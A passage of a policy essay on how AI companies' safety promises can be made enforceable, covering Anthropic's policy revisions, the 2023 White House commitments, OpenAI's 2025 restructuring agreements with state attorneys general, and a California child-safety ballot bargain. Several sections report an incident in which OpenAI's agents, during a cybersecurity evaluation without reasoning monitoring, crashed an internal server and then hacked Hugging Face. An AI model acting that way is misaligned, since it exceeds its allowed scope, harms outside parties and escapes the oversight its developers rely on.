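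Karnofsky is probably right that the promise would have failed when it became hard to keep, and announcing this in advance was better than breaking it quietly. A developer could still bind itself by making smaller promises and letting someone else enforce them, as with the shorter test in the invented case. Publishing a report every six months and letting a reviewer read the full text would burden Anthropic little, and the company could put both into a contract with an outside group at small risk. Version 3.0 makes the promises smaller but leaves the board free to change them.

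His request that people judge changes only on their merits is harder to accept. When a promise has no legal force, the only penalty for breaking it is the anger of people who relied on it. If they forgive every revision that comes with a good argument, voluntary promises won't constrain companies, since a clever company can nearly always find a good argument. But they should be harsher on a company that breaks a promise in secret than on one that withdraws it openly, or companies will have no reason to be open.

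The critics may also be right that Anthropic can't win back the trust it has lost, at least among the people who felt misled. This makes its promises alone less valuable in any future bargain. Anthropic can still offer these people a contract with a good penalty, which works even between parties who don't trust each other. An outside group that supported Anthropic in 2023 without getting anything in return now has a strong reason to ask for such a contract.

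### How companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House

Other AI companies have also made promises that nobody could enforce. In 2023, Anthropic and 14 others made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* estimates how well all 16 had kept those commitments by the end of 2024.

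The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. A company got a point only if they found documents it had published showing that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

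Companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of these hardly build their own models, so the commitment made little sense for them. Others may have good security but prefer not to describe it in public, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company that scored zero therefore hadn't shown that it kept its promise, but may still have kept it.

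The scores also don't measure what the commitments achieved, because a company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway. Nor does a high score guarantee safety. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face about a year and a half after the period the study covers.

The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments or to tell the public about them. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they have done about each one. An outside group can easily request this, and if the report doesn't appear on the agreed date, everyone can see that the company has broken its promise.

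### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei announced Anthropic's promise in an essay on 12 September, where he also called for developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise.

Evaluators inside a company could learn much more than reviewers of a Risk Report, who mostly see what the company has written about itself. The evaluators might notice a dangerous experiment while it was still running, or a safety team that nobody listened to. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its promise.

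Nobody outside the two companies can enforce either promise as announced. OpenAI's promise depends partly on Anthropic's, so if Anthropic backed out, OpenAI would have an excuse to do the same. If a company signs contracts with its evaluators, they could sue for the access it agreed to give them, but they might hesitate if they hoped to work for the company again.

Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports would be a good starting point for contracts with embedded evaluators. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They must keep confidential information secret, but they may publish their other findings, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Contracts with embedded evaluators would also need a fixed term and a rule that the company can't dismiss them for reporting bad news.

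### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Some of it will be easy to check, such as whether a company has a board committee and who its auditor is. The auditor's work matters more and is harder to see. An auditor that the company chooses and pays, with no agreed standard to apply, could easily end up like the ones who visited the factories in Rana Plaza. It is unclear whether any of the six has appointed an auditor because of the accord.

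Deception law might catch a company that falsely claimed to have the promised controls, but probably not one that openly left the accord.

Like other voluntary rules, the accord may delay a law, so an outside group should be careful about praising it. If a company wants the group's endorsement, the group could first ask for a contract that lets it approve the auditor and see the full report.

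## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and commitments held by attorneys general

Eleven months before the White House accord, which its six signatories can leave whenever they like, OpenAI made safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a state can enforce in court. In return, the attorneys general agreed not to object to a change in OpenAI's corporate form. Former employees, charities and labour groups had pressed both attorneys general to resist the change, but were not parties to the deal.

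### Why OpenAI needed two officials to agree

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a commercial subsidiary that raised money from investors. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors reportedly balked at this arrangement after the nonprofit's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business by itself, while the nonprofit would keep some shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

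A charity can't simply give up control of its main asset, because it holds that asset for the public. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Either could have gone to court to block the plan. Investors would be unlikely to put billions into a company that a judge might later take apart, so OpenAI needed both officials to say in advance that they wouldn't object.

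This gave outsiders some influence, even though they had no vote and generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose. They could send the two attorneys general evidence and legal arguments, and make it embarrassing for an elected official to approve a bad deal.

### What the outside groups asked for

Some of the groups wanted different things. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* cites Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had started as a nonprofit, as the precedent for this. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, cared more about who would control the technology. It wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge of the business and keep putting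 the mission ahead of profit.

Both campaigns intensified in April 2025. Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the two attorneys general. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Nobel laureates also opposed the plan.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable mission. OpenAI gave way on the largest point but still disputed the petitioners' case. It also planned to remove the caps on investors' profits, which had reserved returns above the caps for the nonprofit.

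Not For Private Gain sent a second letter on 12 May. When OpenAI proposed giving the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject the plan.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a similar list of conditions the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, merge, or sell major assets.

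These powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last only while the nonprofit holds the shares. The nonprofit's board can decide to give them up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found in the company's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

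The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", without balancing it against profit as they would in an ordinary public benefit corporation. If they delay a dangerous model and the company loses billions, shareholders can't object that the directors ignored their interests. The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security issues", beyond including everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides.

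That committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings. The corporation and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve safety decisions, and had to send Bonta a copy. They have not published the contract, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can veto.

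Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The corporation must publish a report on its mission at least annually. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. But he cannot veto it, so if he objected he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or find grounds to go to court.

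A San Francisco court settles any dispute under the memorandum. The document doesn't set a payment for a breach, so the state would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. The agreement can end only if both sides agree in writing. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If he discovered that it had hidden something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

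Bonta also wanted things that have little to do with safety. The first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the preamble covers jobs and tax revenue at length. A safety group negotiating with OpenAI would have used that bargaining power differently.

### Which demands OpenAI met

The table compares the outcome with what the outside groups wanted. Most of it draws on the comparison Not For Private Gain published in November 2025.

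| What outside groups wanted | What the agreements provide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | It appoints directors and can stop releases, but no longer manages the business | Partly met |
| The mission comes before profit | Only in safety and security decisions | Partly met |
| The attorneys general keep oversight | Meetings, notice and a right to go to court | Largely met |
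| Most directors are independent | Required, but the corporation's board decides who is independent | Partly met |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to help a safer rival | The corporation publishes the promise, but its certificate of incorporation leaves it out | Partly met |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No such right | Refused |
| Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit | No caps; the nonprofit gets 26 per cent of the company | Refused |
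| An independent nonprofit gets the charitable assets | The existing nonprofit keeps its stake | Refused |

The promise to help a rival comes from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, which says OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Delaware says the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, whereas California's memorandum requires it to publish the Charter, which "describes" those principles. California's weaker wording, like that of TXU's carbon target, leaves the company room to dispute what it committed to.

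The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this bonus could make the nonprofit favour speed. The concern seems fair, because the directors who can halt a model also oversee a charity that becomes richer if the company grows quickly.

The Not For Private Gain coalition judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the December 2024 plan. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Both can be right, since Weissman was judging the nonprofit's past behavior and the coalition was mostly comparing legal powers.

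### How much the groups influenced the outcome

Both attorneys general had started their inquiries before the April letters. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the plan. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Jennings credits her own and Bonta's "engagement and prompting" for OpenAI's change of course in May, although some of the groups had been writing to the two offices for a long time by then. Officials naturally credit their own work, but OpenAI had more to fear from her than from a petition.

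OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for keeping the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, two months before the letters, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Since nearly the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit's power to appoint directors also protects those directors from large shareholders. The memorandum mostly preserved the safety committee's existing power to halt releases, which the nonprofit's board had given it in September 2024. This was still worth having, because otherwise the board could have taken that power away.

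Investors wanted the restructuring finished, so each month of review hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the states. This helped the attorneys general, though the investors didn't intend it. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's decision not to object as a "critical regulatory hurdle". Musk was also suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit mission, which gave the company another reason to want official approval.

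The groups probably achieved most by making it politically difficult for the attorneys general to approve the December plan in exchange for money alone. A charity regulator can easily treat a case like this as a question of price, and OpenAI could have raised the nonprofit's stake. The open letters argued that control of the technology mattered too, and the agreements reflect that argument. But Jennings says she had focused on the safety mission from the start, and neither office has said which terms came from outsiders.

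The bargain was between OpenAI and the two states. The groups influenced what the states asked for, but they did not trade anything for these terms. They never offered to stop opposing OpenAI, and several attacked the deal as soon as it was public.

### The safety committee's first year

The best public evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback from anyone at OpenAI. This is more than most company safety committees can show. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, or whether the delays came before or after October 2025, so the memorandum may have had nothing to do with them.

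The Hugging Face hack was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026) compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within a week. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

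It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the hack, which is sensible but comes after the event. The memorandum lets the committee review how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee could have asked for safer testing. But the power to halt a release is little use if an agent escapes during testing and nobody tells the committee.

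The committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that lets a nonprofit committee overrule the corporation on safety.

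In August 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its training and evaluation while it strengthened its safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. There is no public evidence that the committee ordered the slowdown or approved the restart. OpenAI's managers may have made both decisions without it.

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the promises in September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly for lack of public evidence either way. It called OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three, including the duty to consider only the mission when making safety decisions. The coalition wants stricter oversight of OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but it credited OpenAI with compliance where it could. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as the required second director who sits only on the nonprofit's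 board. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

### California sues under other laws

Bonta began investigating the hack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. He sued in November and named as defendants both the corporation and the nonprofit that is supposed to control it.

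California's Attorney General sued under other state laws, which the memorandum allows because it reserves each side's rights in other litigation. The memorandum may also have been a weaker tool than the Unfair Competition Law because it sets no fines. To prove that directors had considered profit in a safety decision, the state would need records of their discussions, which a careful board can avoid creating.

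The memorandum doesn't seem to have given Bonta the information he needed either. OpenAI agreed to provide "timely information about its operations" for its regular meetings with his office. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a general duty to inform was too vague, and he should have asked for a report within days whenever OpenAI lost control of a model.

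### Attempts to reopen the deal

Musk's lawsuit could have threatened the restructuring, but in May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The trial produced new evidence. In EyesOnOpenAI (2026), the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal. One of its concerns was a $20 billion contract that OpenAI had signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Greg Brockman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. The coalition wanted Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, which mattered because his promise not to object depended on full disclosure. He doesn't appear to have reopened the agreement.

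Voters haven't had a say either. The closest they came was probably Alexander Oldham's abandoned ballot measures.

### Relying on a public official

An attorney general has advantages over an advocacy group as the holder of a promise. The office has lawyers and subpoena power, and it doesn't need to raise money for each case. It will also probably outlast many AI safety groups.

But the groups that pressed for these terms can't enforce any of them. They can write reports and letters, but an official decides whether to act. Voters in both states elect their attorney general every four years, and a successor may care less about AI safety or more about keeping OpenAI in the state. The L.A. Times reports that investment in AI, half of it in Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. A future California attorney general could ignore breaches, or could agree with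 OpenAI to end the memorandum, without the groups' consent. Delaware's conditions would remain, but a new attorney general there could neglect them too.

A group in this position could ask the official to write protections into the agreement. The memorandum could have required OpenAI to publish its 21-day notices and the committee's contract, so that outsiders would know when to object. It could also have required public notice before the two sides ended the memorandum. California lets its attorney general authorise private parties to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. A coalition could ask for that permission in advance, though an official may not want to share control of the case.

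The best time for an official to ask for commitments is while the developer still needs something from them. That time may come again soon with OpenAI, which reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. If the sale would weaken the Class N shares, the nonprofit must give Bonta or his successor 21 days' notice before agreeing to it.

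## Common Sense Media, OpenAI and the California ballot measure

In October 2025, two weeks before California's attorney general signed his agreement with OpenAI, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a child-safety bill called AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, to minors if the chatbots might foreseeably do things like encourage self-harm or talk about sex. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then threatened to put similar rules on the ballot. By January it had dropped that threat in exchange for OpenAI's support of a milder measure. This was one of the few explicit bargains between an AI developer and an outside group.

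Newsom called the conversations the bill targeted "abhorrent" but feared it would lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a later bill. He signed a narrower bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companies to follow a protocol when users mention suicide and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". OpenAI's lobbyists had been among the opponents of the vetoed bill.

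### Two rival measures

On 22 October Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense Media, filed the California Kids AI Safety Act. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the measure reused much of the vetoed bill and went further, for example by sorting AI products for children into four levels of risk and requiring schools to ban smartphones during lessons.

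OpenAI responded in December with its own measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). It mostly repeated SB 243, so on its own it would have changed very little. But it named Common Sense's measure in a clause that let only the measure with more votes take effect. CalMatters reports that critics called the filing manipulative and thought OpenAI meant it to block stronger protections.

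### How a ballot measure changes a company's outside option

Before Steyer filed his measure, OpenAI had little reason to bargain with him, because without a deal it only had to comply with SB 243. The measure made having no deal riskier for OpenAI, since California voters can pass a law that the governor would veto. Fighting a measure is also expensive. MultiState puts total spending by ballot campaigns in 2024 at nearly $400 million, and CalMatters says that Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on a single measure in 2020. A company that loses can't easily undo the result, because California's legislature can change a law passed by voters only if the voters agree or the law itself allows it.

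Suppose a measure would cost a developer $400 million if it became law, and that voters are 80 per cent likely to pass it if nobody campaigns against it. Doing nothing costs the developer 0.8 × 400 = $320 million on average. If a $50 million campaign would cut the measure's chances to 50 per cent, campaigning costs 50 + 0.5 × 400 = $250 million on average. The developer should accept any compromise that costs it less than $250 million.

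A rival measure strengthens the developer's bargaining position. Suppose, using invented figures, that spending the same $50 million on a rival cuts the original's chance of taking effect to 30 per cent. If the rival just restates existing law, the developer's expected cost falls to 50 + 0.3 × 400 = $170 million, and so does the most it will concede. A company might therefore pay for a measure that barely changes the law.

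Common Sense's threat was credible but far from overwhelming. The group needed 546,651 valid signatures, and its backers had announced only $1 million. Polls showed strong support for regulating chatbots, but months of hostile advertising might have weakened it, and voters confused by two similar measures might have rejected both.

In California, sponsors can withdraw a measure until the state certifies it for the ballot, so they can offer to withdraw it in exchange for a law. They have the most leverage just before the deadline (25 June in 2026), when they have already collected the required signatures. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew a privacy measure on the last possible day, after the legislature had passed the California Consumer Privacy Act.

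### The merger of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced that a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would replace both of theirs. Common Sense Media (2026) claimed to have written it, but legally it was an amendment to OpenAI's filing, which Thomas Hiltachk's law firm had submitted the day before. Amending a filing that the state was already reviewing probably saved time, but it meant that Common Sense could not withdraw the measure. Only the official proponent can do that, and the proponent was still the lawyer who had filed OpenAI's version.

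The table compares the three measures. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), the state's official analysis, is the main source for the original. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is the main source for the merged version.

| | Common Sense's original | OpenAI's rival | Merged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None mentioned in the official analysis | None; some duties apply only to users the company knows are minors | Companies estimate each user's age range and apply safeguards if they can't tell |
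| Audits | State-certified auditors, with summaries in a public database | None; a yearly report on suicide protocols | Yearly independent audits, with the full reports confidential |
| Attorney general | Penalties of $25,000 per violation | No penalties of its own | Up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information |
| Families' right to sue | $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child) or three times their losses, whichever is greater | $1,000 per violation or their losses, whichever is greater, as in SB 243 | As in SB 243 for the existing duties; none for the new ones |
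| Companion chatbots | Banned for under-18s if capable of listed harms | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and a suicide protocol | Allowed, with reasonable measures against emotional dependence and some romantic role-play |

The merged measure was stricter than existing law but much milder than Common Sense's original proposal. OpenAI accepted audits, age estimation, parental controls and a ban on targeting advertisements at children based on their activity on other sites. Common Sense gave up the ban on the riskiest chatbots, the smartphone rule, the larger penalties and families' right to sue over the new duties.

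Common Sense also overstated the measure in its announcement, saying it would prevent AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The measure's text covered romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with the child's real relationships.

OpenAI also reportedly agreed to put at least $10 million into the campaign, ten times what Common Sense's backers had announced for the original measure. The money was meant to help pass the merged measure, so California's ban on paying sponsors to abandon a measure probably didn't apply.

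In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. OpenAI needed that credibility because it faced several lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for delusions and suicides. It also faced ballot proposals aimed at its corporate structure, so it had good reason to settle one of its disputes.

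OpenAI probably gave up little by making some of its concessions. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) shows that OpenAI was already planning wider age checks in October so that it could offer erotica to verified adults. A law would have required its rivals to check ages too.

### Objections from other child-safety groups

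On 4 February officers of eight groups wrote to the leaders of four legislative committees, asking them to scrutinise the measure. In the letter, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected most strongly to the measure's limits on liability. Many of its duties concerned only "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. If a chatbot left a child deeply distressed but physically unhurt, the harm would often fall outside that definition. The attorney general could penalise a company for lacking safeguards but, according to the letter, not for the harm itself.

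The measure would also have barred anyone from using the new duties to bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which California later used against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state would have lost a useful tool against developers that broke those duties.

Some of the letter's other objections are weaker. It said that the measure appeared to block class actions under any law. The clause protected a child's right to sue individually under other laws. It did not extend that protection to class actions, but it did not expressly ban them either, though a company would certainly have argued that it did ban them. The letter also suggested that OpenAI might escape the privacy rules because it was a nonprofit, although by then a public benefit corporation ran its business. The full audit reports would have been secret, but the measure required the state to publish summaries of them,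 without specifying how much the summaries had to reveal.

The groups also disliked that later changes would need a two-thirds vote in each house and would have to further the measure's purposes. John Bennett, who signed the letter for the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that legislators would not be able to update the law in a year or two if new dangers appeared. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) describes the measure as an ordinary statute, although Padilla objected that it would put the rules into the state constitution.

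Under California's usual rule, any change to the measure would have needed another public vote. The two-thirds clause was looser, but it would still have made it hard for a later legislature to weaken the measure. Outside groups that want a commitment to last should welcome this kind of protection when the terms are good, but the groups in this case thought the terms were bad.

### One group settling for many

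Bennett's first complaint was that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had been working together on strong bills with legislators such as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064. OpenAI could now tell legislators that a leading children's group supported its preferred terms, which made the other groups' opposition less valuable.

The deal could also have affected people outside the talks more than the TXU deal did. After Environmental Defense reached its agreement with TXU's buyers, the neighbours of the Oak Grove plant could still sue. The merged measure would have set the rules for every family in California, though only if voters approved it.

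Common Sense had good reason to negotiate alone, since a coalition of nine groups might never have agreed on anything. But allied groups can agree in advance on a few terms that none of them will give up, such as families' right to sue, and leave the rest to whoever negotiates. Bennett also thought Steyer had compromised too early. He said advocates usually propose something very strong and then use it to bargain in the legislature. Steyer had made his concessions before legislators got involved.

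Common Sense didn't directly address the letter's objections. It told KQED that the measure would be the "strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country", whether voters or legislators passed it. When announcing the merger, Steyer had said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children. His argument is a reasonable defence of compromising, but it doesn't explain why families should lose the right to sue.

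### From the ballot to the legislature

The sponsors shelved the measure in February 2026 and turned to the legislature. Steyer had been open to this since at least January, when he told reporters that a fast-tracked law would save the cost of a ballot campaign, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

But shelving the measure removed the threat long before legislators had passed anything. If Common Sense mainly wanted leverage over the legislature, it would have done better to keep gathering signatures and offer to withdraw the measure if a good bill became law before the June deadline. That would probably have cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI might not have paid for a campaign to force through a bill stricter than the one it had agreed to.

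In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), dated 26 March, Steyer backed two identical bills, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly, by Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. That month OpenAI was still promoting the merged measure. Lehane (2026) called advancing it the "next step" for California.

By April, four of the eight groups behind the February letter supported SB 1119. A fifth, the Children's Advocacy Institute, opposed the bill because it wanted stronger protection against emotional manipulation. Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought severe emotional harm was too hard to define. The Senate committee's lists of supporters and opponents did not include OpenAI.

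Much of SB 1119 seems to have come from the merged measure. Both required yearly risk assessments, a published child safety policy, a crisis protocol, parental controls and independent audits. The merged measure and the committee's summary of SB 1119 both list "usage reminders and disclosures, age-appropriate risk prompts, and other protective design features". The legislators either started from the merged measure or shared a draft with the people who wrote it.

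They also restored much of what Common Sense had given up. The April version covered severe psychological harm and allowed any child who suffered actual harm from a violation to sue.

### OpenAI's support for SB 1119

Legislators amended SB 1119 on Friday 28 August, three days before the final vote. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, one change narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Altman had tried to lobby Newsom on the bill that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke. It is unclear whether Altman had anything to do with the amendments.

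In a letter to Newsom dated the same Friday, OpenAI (2026) supported the bill and praised legislators for trying to preserve chatbots' memory of earlier conversations. The April version would have required deleting children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. OpenAI may have offered its support in return for milder terms, but the dates alone don't prove it.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its authors called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits.

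SB 1119 is stricter than the merged measure in several ways. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* says that families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. Harmful outputs include excessive flattery, romantic role-play and emotional manipulation that isolates children from friends and family. Only a parent can change some default settings, such as time limits, whereas the merged measure let companies allow children to change settings if they told the parents.

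The new law also requires companies to use the age signals that phones and app stores will have to provide under another California law. The merged measure had made those signals optional, which the groups also objected to.

But the law is easier to weaken than the merged measure would have been, because a later legislature can amend it by a simple majority. It also lacks the ban that led Newsom to veto AB 1064. Families still can't sue over a missing audit or risk assessment, so they depend on public officials to enforce those duties.

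### Who got what from the bargain

The January agreement was an exchange in which each side dropped its own measure and backed a joint one. But Common Sense never got a binding commitment from it, because the joint measure did not become law. There is also no public sign of a contract requiring OpenAI to support a bill instead, so OpenAI was free to oppose SB 1119.

If voters had passed the merged measure, OpenAI would have gotten milder terms in exchange for campaign money and for dropping a rival measure that it had filed only after Common Sense filed its own. Those terms would still have improved on SB 243. Whether Common Sense should have accepted them depends on its chances of winning with its original measure, which nobody knows.

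It's harder to tell how much the bargain contributed to SB 1119. The shared wording is good evidence that the merged measure gave legislators a draft to work from. It doesn't show that the agreement made OpenAI support the bill or persuaded Newsom to sign it, because OpenAI and Newsom both faced a lot of other pressure. Raine's parents were suing OpenAI, and his mother spoke at the news conference when Newsom signed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* reports that Meta had agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims over harm to children. Meta and YouTube had also lost a case about social media addiction earlier in the year.

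OpenAI's position had changed too. On 18 August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many of the protections in the bill, so it would have less to change to comply. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company supported three other California AI bills in September, which suggests a broader change in strategy.

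The threat of a ballot measure most likely brought OpenAI into negotiations and gave legislators a draft that a leading developer had already accepted. Lawsuits and public anger then helped legislators make the draft stricter. The groups that refused to endorse the merged measure probably also helped, since the final law restored part of the right to sue that they had complained about losing.

An AI safety group could use a ballot measure in the same way, but only for a demand that voters care about. Many parents already worry about what a chatbot might say to their child. Getting half a million signatures for outside testing of unreleased models would be harder, and a developer that knew this would have little reason to negotiate.

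## The proposed trade of state AI laws for federal safety rules

Congress can override SB 53 and other state AI laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. AI companies want this because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Safety groups want Congress to pass binding rules for the most capable models, which it has never done. In late 2025, two policy writers proposed that each side support the other's goal.

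The industry's allies had recently failed to get preemption without offering anything in return. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The bargain that Ball and Leicht proposed

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, suggested that Congress override many state AI laws and, in return, turn the requirements of SB 53 into federal law. A week later, Anton Leicht endorsed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, but thought Ball was offering safety groups too little, because they already had SB 53 and Congress seemed unlikely to take it away soon. Leicht thought they would need at least light testing of models before release, or minimal regulation of the developers themselves.

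In exchange, safety groups would accept preemption that covered more subjects than the federal rules did. For example, Congress might regulate only catastrophic risks while overriding state laws on other subjects where fifty different rules would be a burden. The groups would also have to leave out demands about AI's everyday harms, because each extra demand would make the bill less attractive to the industry.

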